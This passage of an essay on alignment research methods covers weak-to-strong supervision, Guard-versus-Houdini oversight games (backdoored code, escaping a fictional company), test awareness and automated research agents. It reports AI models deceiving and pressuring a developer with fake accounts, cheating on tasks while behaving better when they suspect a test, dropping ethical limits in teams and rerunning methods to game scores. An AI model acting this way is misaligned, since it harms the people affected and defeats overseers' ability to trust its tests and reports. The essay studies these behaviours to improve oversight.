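Simple arithmetic shows how much difference persistence makes. Suppose that an experiment leaves a team with probability p that a technique works on today's models. Write q₁ for the chance that it will work on the next generation if it works now, and q₀ for the chance that it will work on the next generation if it doesn't work now:

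P(works later) = p·q₁ + (1 − p)·q₀

The figures below are invented. They assume that p is 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure.

| Claim | q₁ | q₀ | Works later, after a success | Works later, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can do a certain subtask | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| A fixed monitor catches escapes | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

If a current model can do the subtask, later models almost certainly can too, but if it fails, they may still succeed. A monitor that fails on a current model will almost certainly fail on later ones, and even one that works now is more likely than not to fail on them. Existence proofs on today's models are therefore most useful for claims that become more likely to be true as models become more capable, and falsification experiments for claims that become less likely. A company that requires a probability of 0.75 could rely on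 the monitor for its current model after a successful test, but would have to repeat the test for the next model.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If researchers can measure how a result changes with a model's ability, they don't have to guess q₁. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced one way to do this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They asked whether a strong model that learns from a weaker one can still use abilities its supervisor lacks. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system that knows more than they do.

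The procedure, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out, involves three training runs. Researchers first train a small model on correct answers, which makes it the weak supervisor. The supervisor then labels new examples, including some it gets wrong, and a large model (the student) trains on those labels. Finally, the researchers train the large model on correct answers instead, to find the ceiling that it could reach with perfect supervision. The main measure is the **performance gap recovered** (PGR):

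PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, PGR is (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0. PGR is calculated in the same way as the share of the gap that debate closes in a sandwiching experiment, but here the student has to improve on its supervisor without any debate or advice.

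In the best-known result, GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required changing the training objective to reinforce GPT-4's own confident answers, which improved results on most of the 22 language datasets. The change helps only if the stronger model's own answers are better than the weaker model's labels, and a stronger model with bad aims might be confident in the wrong answers.

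Burns and colleagues also studied why the method works, because they wanted reasons to trust it when the stakes are higher. They looked at whether students imitate their supervisors' mistakes and at how salient a task is to the student, meaning how readily the student can pick it out from what it learned earlier. Both could change as models become more capable. A future model trained on a great deal of human writing may be very good at predicting people's mistakes, and so may learn to reproduce them. Language tasks are also familiar from ordinary text, whereas a judgement that no person has ever made may be much less salient. A high PGR on today's tasks might therefore not persist with stronger models.

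*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that, on an image-recognition benchmark, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was substantial when the supervisor's performance was close to the student's ceiling of 0.74, but fell steadily as the gap widened. This trend is a warning for people supervising a far more capable system, because the gap would be wide.

PGR can mislead in both directions, however. Suppose a student recovers 3 points of a 4-point gap and later, with a worse supervisor, 6 points of a 20-point gap. PGR falls from 0.75 to 0.30 even though the student's gain over its supervisor has doubled. But the unrecovered part of the gap has grown from 1 point to 14, which matters more to someone who needs the model to do its best. A one-point error in the student's score also changes PGR by 0.25 when the gap is only 4 points. Researchers should therefore report all three scores at every gap.

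*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, attributes the student's main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The supervisor needs to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, and the student should not train so long that it fits the supervisor's mistakes. For one kind of prediction problem, the paper also proves that under certain assumptions a student can beat its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. A team can measure disagreement without an answer key, but it would need a separate argument that the assumptions hold.

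### How oversight changes with the gap

In weak-to-strong experiments, the student isn't trying to defeat its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which it is. One model, the Guard, tries to keep control of a usually stronger model, called Houdini, that tries to get round it. Every model receives one rating for playing Guard and another for playing Houdini. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess:

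P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a Guard 400 points behind should win one game in 11.

The researchers then looked at how these ratings depend on general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model is too weak to play, and its rating in the game is flat. Between g₁ and g₂, the rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂, it is flat again because there is nothing more to gain:

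rating(g) = R₁ if g ≤ g₁; R₁ + α(g − g₁) if g₁ < g < g₂; R₂ if g ≥ g₂

The slope α is the number of rating points that a model gains for each point of general ability.

They tested the curve on a simple game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win on their next turn, because the opponent can get no further than 20. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also winning positions. Once a model finds this strategy, more ability doesn't help, and the ratings levelled off there. A researcher who had tested only the weakest models would have concluded that ability makes no difference, and one who had tested only middling models would have predicted that ratings would keep rising.

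The four oversight games behaved very differently:

| Game | What the Guard must do | Guard's rating as ability grows | Houdini's rating as ability grows | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which side is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
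| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model helps align a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the researchers looked for the number of steps with the best overall chance. Suppose both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, and the Guard leads by 200 when the two models are equally able. Covering a gap of 400 in one step succeeds 24 per cent of the time. With two steps of 200, each succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and both succeed 25 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100, each succeeds 64 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 17 per cent.

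Judging a method requires knowing where its trend starts as well as its direction. In Wargames, more ability helps the Guard and hardly helps Houdini, but the Guard starts so far behind that oversight succeeds less than a tenth of the time. Debate has a similar trend and a much better starting point, and its oversight succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time. Even that is far below the standards that Engels and colleagues cite from other industries, such as fewer than one aircraft fatality per 100,000 hours.

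Knowing what causes a trend also helps in judging how far it will continue. In Backdoor Code, a stronger Houdini wins more often mainly because more of its backdoors work. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the Guard. Improvement from this source should stop once nearly every backdoor works, so extrapolating the trend much further would be a mistake. But the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people, and stronger models might start to hide them better in large programs.

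These ratings come from models from early 2025 or earlier, and the success rates fall further when the supervised system is stronger. The favourable result for debate depends partly on the questions, because on one of the four datasets neither side's rating changed much with ability. The experiment also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but more advanced models might work together to deceive the judge.

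### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. It can distort any measured trend, since successive models may behave better in tests only because they are better at recognising them. In the oversight games, a Houdini that held back would make the Guard look stronger than it is. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a student might answer carefully when questions look like a test and less honestly elsewhere.

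The problem already occurs in practice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In May, AISI had drawn on interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might erode, and it has since tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

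A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic's investigators examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 and found that awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

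Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), measured such an effect in a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On a task with an obvious way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a benchmark of similar traps, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap.

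These figures show that clean runs are weaker evidence of honesty when a model is aware that it may be being tested. Compare a model that never cheats with one that cheats 34 per cent of the time, or 7 per cent when the prompt mentions a benchmark. If the prompt doesn't mention a benchmark, the second model would get through ten independent runs without cheating only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.66¹⁰), so ten clean runs have a likelihood ratio of about 64 in favour of the model that never cheats. If the prompt does mention one, the second model would produce ten clean runs 48 per cent of the time (0.93¹⁰), and the ratio falls to about 2.

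More generally, suppose that a well-behaved model always passes a test. A badly behaved model recognises the test and behaves itself with probability r, and otherwise the test catches it with probability d. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of

1 / (1 − (1 − r)d)

If d is 0.9 and the model never recognises the test, the ratio is 10. It falls to 1.8 if r is 0.5, and to 1.04 if r is 0.96. AISI's 96 per cent is not an estimate of r, because a model can consider that it may be under test without changing its behaviour. Nobody can use a clean result with confidence until someone has estimated r.

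Running more tests may not help. If the model in the last case had an independent 4 per cent chance of missing the signs in each test, 100 clean tests would raise the ratio to about 39. But if one feature shared by every test, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, reveals that they are all tests, the ratio stays at about 1.04 even after 100 tests.

Test awareness can also leave researchers unable to explain why newer models behave better. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, and both Anthropic and AISI then found it the most aggressive of the models they examined. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. An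 experiment like peralice's could help settle this, since making a test harder to recognise should shrink the improvement only if the models were recognising the test.

Bad behaviour remains informative even when a model suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the circumstances of the attack. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, whatever the model writes about being in a simulation. A falsification experiment can therefore refute the claim that a model is safe even when passing the same test would hardly support that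 claim.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had to rely partly on clean results. It argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its listed limitations include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes and that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to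 veto it but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A conclusion that rests on a model's limited ability may not hold for stronger models, because each new model weakens the reason for it. METR's doubt about the methods is also a doubt about how strongly their results count as evidence. If an assessment would give a low rating 95 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 80 per cent of the time when the risk is high, a low rating has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

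Developers can estimate the second of those figures by running the whole assessment on models trained to misbehave only when they see no sign of a test. Anthropic's audit of open saboteurs was an easier test. If an assessment rated 18 out of 20 test-aware saboteurs as low risk, a low rating for a new model would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 at most. If it rated only one of the 20 as low risk, the ratio could be as high as 20, at least for new models that are no better at recognising tests than the saboteurs.

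## Choosing the next experiment and deciding when to stop

New models can make old results obsolete, so alignment teams have to decide again and again what to test next. This order suits most of those decisions:

1. Name the decision that a result could change and the person who will make it.
2. Look for evidence that already exists.
3. Test the necessary condition that is most likely to fail for the time its test takes.
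4. If the technique survives, try to demonstrate that it works.
5. Before any of the tests begin, write down what would end the programme.

A demonstration should come earlier if it requires very few resources, or if the technique looks so unlikely to work that only a success could change the decision.

The team that wants non-experts to check code in pieces could do the second step in a day. Suppose a public database describes 200 security flaws in similar programs, and the team finds that someone looking at a single piece could have spotted 120 of them. Checkers who each see one piece could then catch at most about 60 per cent of such flaws, however good they are. If an experienced reviewer catches 80 per cent, this version of the method can't match the reviewer, and the team can skip a week of testing.

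### Evidence from ordinary organisations

In a 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that supporters of factored cognition were ignoring evidence of this kind. Companies split up problems every day, and he thought anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people would know they do it badly. He expected sandwiching experiments to be just as predictable. Business owners who know no law have worked with lawyers for centuries, yet he expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract. He called the post deliberately one-sided and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

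One commenter thought that people could trade examples for and against factored cognition forever. Wentworth replied that the existing world provides far more evidence than any other source, and that this evidence takes far fewer resources to gather. He added that factored cognition depends on most real problems being splittable, so endless examples of problems that people split badly would be enough to refute it.

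Critics answered that copies of one AI differ from employees. Wei Dai pointed out that in economic theories of the firm, most inefficiency comes from people wanting different things, whereas copies would share values and their labour would be almost free. Shah added that a company has to teach a new procedure to every employee, while a developer has to teach it to a model only once, so copies could follow much more elaborate procedures for the same effort. Wentworth accepted Shah's point and said testing such procedures on people should be a high priority.

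He did not accept that shared goals would solve the problem. At the startups he had worked for, about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house early in the pandemic, where housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about going out. They then agreed that each person would pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19, which ended most of the negotiation. They had trusted each other all along, but with the price they could quickly see how much a risk affected everyone else.

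Wentworth's evidence is easy to gather, but it can't settle whether AI copies would split problems as badly as people do. Even if companies proved beyond doubt that people split problems badly, there may be only a 50 per cent chance that the cause lies in splitting itself, so that AI copies would fail too. If the cause is peculiar to people, AI copies might have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, which makes their overall chance 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. Evidence from another thousand companies would leave it at 25 per cent, because they also consist of people. Only evidence about the cause, or about AI copies, could lower it further.

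Endless examples of bad splits also don't show that most problems are unsplittable, since there may be endless examples of good splits too. Researchers would have to sample problems and count how many can be split.

The critics' claim is easier to test now than it was in 2022. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. In ten tasks they wrote a business proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits, and in two they wrote software. Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Agents working on a narrow part of a task often dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole. When some agents refused to take part in a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried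 on.

Single agents refused more often, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this explains only part of their lead. On a scale from 1 to 7, they led by 2.92 points with refusals included and 2.27 without them.

Both sides can claim some support from this. A team of copies outperformed one copy, as Shah expected, but, as Wentworth expected, a common goal did not prevent coordination failures. However, in the two software tasks, the researchers made it impossible to satisfy both the business goal and the ethical goal, so a team would tend to score worse on ethics just by being better at its assignment. The agents also had no special training in working together, the advantage Shah had in mind.

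The dispute would have been easier to judge if more people had written down their predictions. Wentworth recalled hearing about Ought's "then-upcoming" experiment in the summer of 2019 and expecting it to fail. But the relay he described had finished in November 2018, so he misremembered either the date or the experiment. Shah, by contrast, could quote a forecast written before anyone had played. The commenter who was tired of examples asked what preregistration (publicly recording a study's plan and predictions before the results are known) would look like in alignment research, and how the field could update on results together and remember them.

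### Alternating between building and refuting

In 1989, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch surveyed about 100 proofs that networks of computers cannot do certain things. A reader of Christiano's post on his research methodology quoted her advice on finding such proofs. Lynch and her colleagues would look for an algorithm until they got stuck, then try to prove that none could exist until they got stuck again, then switch back. The reason one algorithm fails may apply to all of them, and a gap in an impossibility proof may suggest an algorithm. Her guesses about whether an algorithm existed had been wrong about half the time.

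Lynch gave an example of the risk in working on only one side. Her group had proved that a network that loses packets cannot deliver messages reliably if it has a limited number of packet labels and a limit on how many packets a message needs in the best case. The limit on packets looked like a technicality, and the group was trying to prove the result without it when other researchers found an algorithm that worked with a limited number of labels. The algorithm was useless in practice because each message needed more packets than the last, but it showed that the result the group was trying to prove was false.

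An alignment team can alternate between existence-proof and falsification experiments in the same way. If non-experts fail to check a program because they can't tell what each piece is for, the team can test whether any short description would be enough. If that test doesn't refute the method, the team can use the descriptions that worked best in its next attempt at a demonstration.

Specialising in one kind of experiment can also make sense. Building a new technique can take months of practice, while the critics of sparse autoencoders needed only public models and a good idea for a control. People who have spent those months may also be slow to accept evidence that the technique fails. This matters less in Lynch's field, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. In an experiment, someone has to choose the baseline, instructions and settings, and an enthusiast can bias all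 three without noticing. A team could therefore alternate between the two kinds of experiment while it develops a technique, then give the final test to people who gain nothing if the technique works.

### Stopping rules and unpublished failures

A failed demonstration nearly always leaves room for another try, so a team that sets no limit on how many failures it can explain away will never have a reason to stop. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to look for ways of training a strong model with a weaker one's labels. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was 0.5 points, which could easily have been noise. They suspected "an elicitation failure on our part" rather than a basic limit of the method. They may be right, and they named two better ways of drawing out the model's judgements that someone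 could test.

A team could use the earlier estimates for the code-checking method to set a limit on failed attempts. After non-experts pass the necessary-condition test, the probability that the method works is 0.50. If several teams then try the month-long existence-proof experiment one after another and fail, the probability falls to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 after the first four failures. The fifth failure lowers it to 0.26, below the funder's threshold of 0.29, which is a reason to stop even though each failure is easy to excuse on its own.

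Under this rule, the funder would abandon a third of good methods, because five independent attempts at a method that works would all fail 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). The funder could allow a sixth attempt, but only if a control has shown that something specific was wrong, for example if expert programmers failed with the same materials.

Wentworth recalls asking Christiano what he would do if Ought's experiments failed. Christiano said he would return to more foundational research, and he later did. This plan is better than none, but it doesn't specify which results would count as failure.

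Ending a programme and giving up a claim are also different decisions. Lynch noticed that engineers often keep working on a problem after someone has proved it impossible, because they can often settle for something that works with high enough probability. She thought the proof may still lead them to state more precisely what their system achieves.

People outside a project mostly hear about successes, which can mislead them. Suppose 20 groups try a technique that doesn't work, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false success. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group gets a false success. If only groups with a false success publish, readers won't see the failures.

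Wen and colleagues note that researchers typically publish their final successes and leave out promising ideas that failed, whereas AI agents record every failed attempt by default. Recording a failure is useful even without the explanation that Steinhardt wanted, because readers cannot judge a successful attempt without knowing how many attempts there were.

### A thousand cheap attempts

In the same study, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered 97 per cent of the performance gap. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent.

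The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model from many random starting points, kept the best-scoring version, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on new datasets. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics.

Cheap attempts make chance successes unavoidable. Suppose agents try 1,000 methods, of which five really work. A working method passes the test 80 per cent of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 1 per cent of the time:

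| | Methods that work | Methods that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 5 | 995 |
| Pass the first test | 4 | About 10 |
| Also pass a fresh test | 3.2 | 0.1 |

Only 29 per cent of the methods that pass the first test really work, compared with 97 per cent of those that also pass a second, independent test. Only about 14 methods need the second test, so running it takes little work. Designing it may be much harder, because it must avoid whatever let the bad methods pass the first one.

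Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a search of about this size in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). Their agents produced 1,601 proposals for training small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks.

For each behaviour, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel until scores stopped rising, for at most 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method and described it in a short paper. The system froze the paper before anyone saw a result. Other models checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

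The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an independent test of the winner. For that they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods reduced bad behaviour in Petri's tests in almost every case, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

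The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 safety researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers tackled. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues call the winning method's score "biased upwards". If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was.

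Another experiment shows why the fresh tests mattered. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads), its winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same behaviour, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on the other. Three larger teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark got similar results. Repeating the original test with new random numbers would not have revealed this problem, because the methods did work on that test.

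Luck also played a part. A monitor found 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its behaviour, but none became a reported winner.

The safeguards were less effective at catching side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly damaged one of three general abilities. Models trained with the ten winning methods all scored lower on the instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods passed because the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. If the training had no effect and each score independently had an even chance of falling, all ten would fall once in 1,024 times. Some runs shared a starting model, so the true chance is higher, but the training probably did some harm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge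 that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

The frozen papers are a form of preregistration because they stop an agent from changing its account of a method afterwards. But they contain no prediction and don't specify what score would count against the idea. The 48-hour limit also ends a search without settling whether to give up on the approach.

Large searches could also make failures more informative. If a kind of technique can work, and each attempt has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of finding a version that does, 1,000 attempts would all fail only 0.7 per cent of the time, so a complete failure would be strong evidence against the technique. But agents tend to converge on the same ideas. In the work on flattery, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers. If 1,000 attempts amount to only 20 different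 ideas, they would all fail 90 per cent of the time even if the technique can work, so the failure would be very weak evidence against it. Anyone who reports a null result from an automated search should therefore also report how varied the attempts were.

### Which alignment work experiments can check

Chen and colleagues' method needs a behaviour that researchers can already measure. Anthropic cautions that even tools like Petri only approximate real misalignment, and that nobody has tested whether the improvements persist through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

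The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users, has improved. In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was sound and what it means, but new experiments can test their interpretation. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research in this category, including the studies of emergent misalignment and weak-to-strong generalisation. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, because no experiment or proof can settle the matter in time. His examples include identifying new threats and writing overall safety arguments.

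Conceptual work can become testable. Christiano's proposal for amplification was conceptual in 2018, and researchers can now test parts of it. A story about how a model far more capable than today's might fail is still conceptual, however detailed it is.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the work that experiments can check, and thinks this automation could help with the rest. One of his examples is a form of sandwiching. Developers would keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields would try to reproduce those results using the model and some oversight method.

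String theorists can grade the answers in that experiment, but nobody can grade an argument that a future system will be safe in the same way. Carlsmith accepts that people disagree far more, and for longer, about such questions. He suggests starting with narrower questions on which experts often agree, such as whether a philosophical objection is strong. An oversight method that fails even on these should not be used to approve a safety argument. If it succeeds, people would still need to look for mistakes in the safety argument itself, and a mistake they miss could do much more harm than a failed training run, which a developer can usually repeat.
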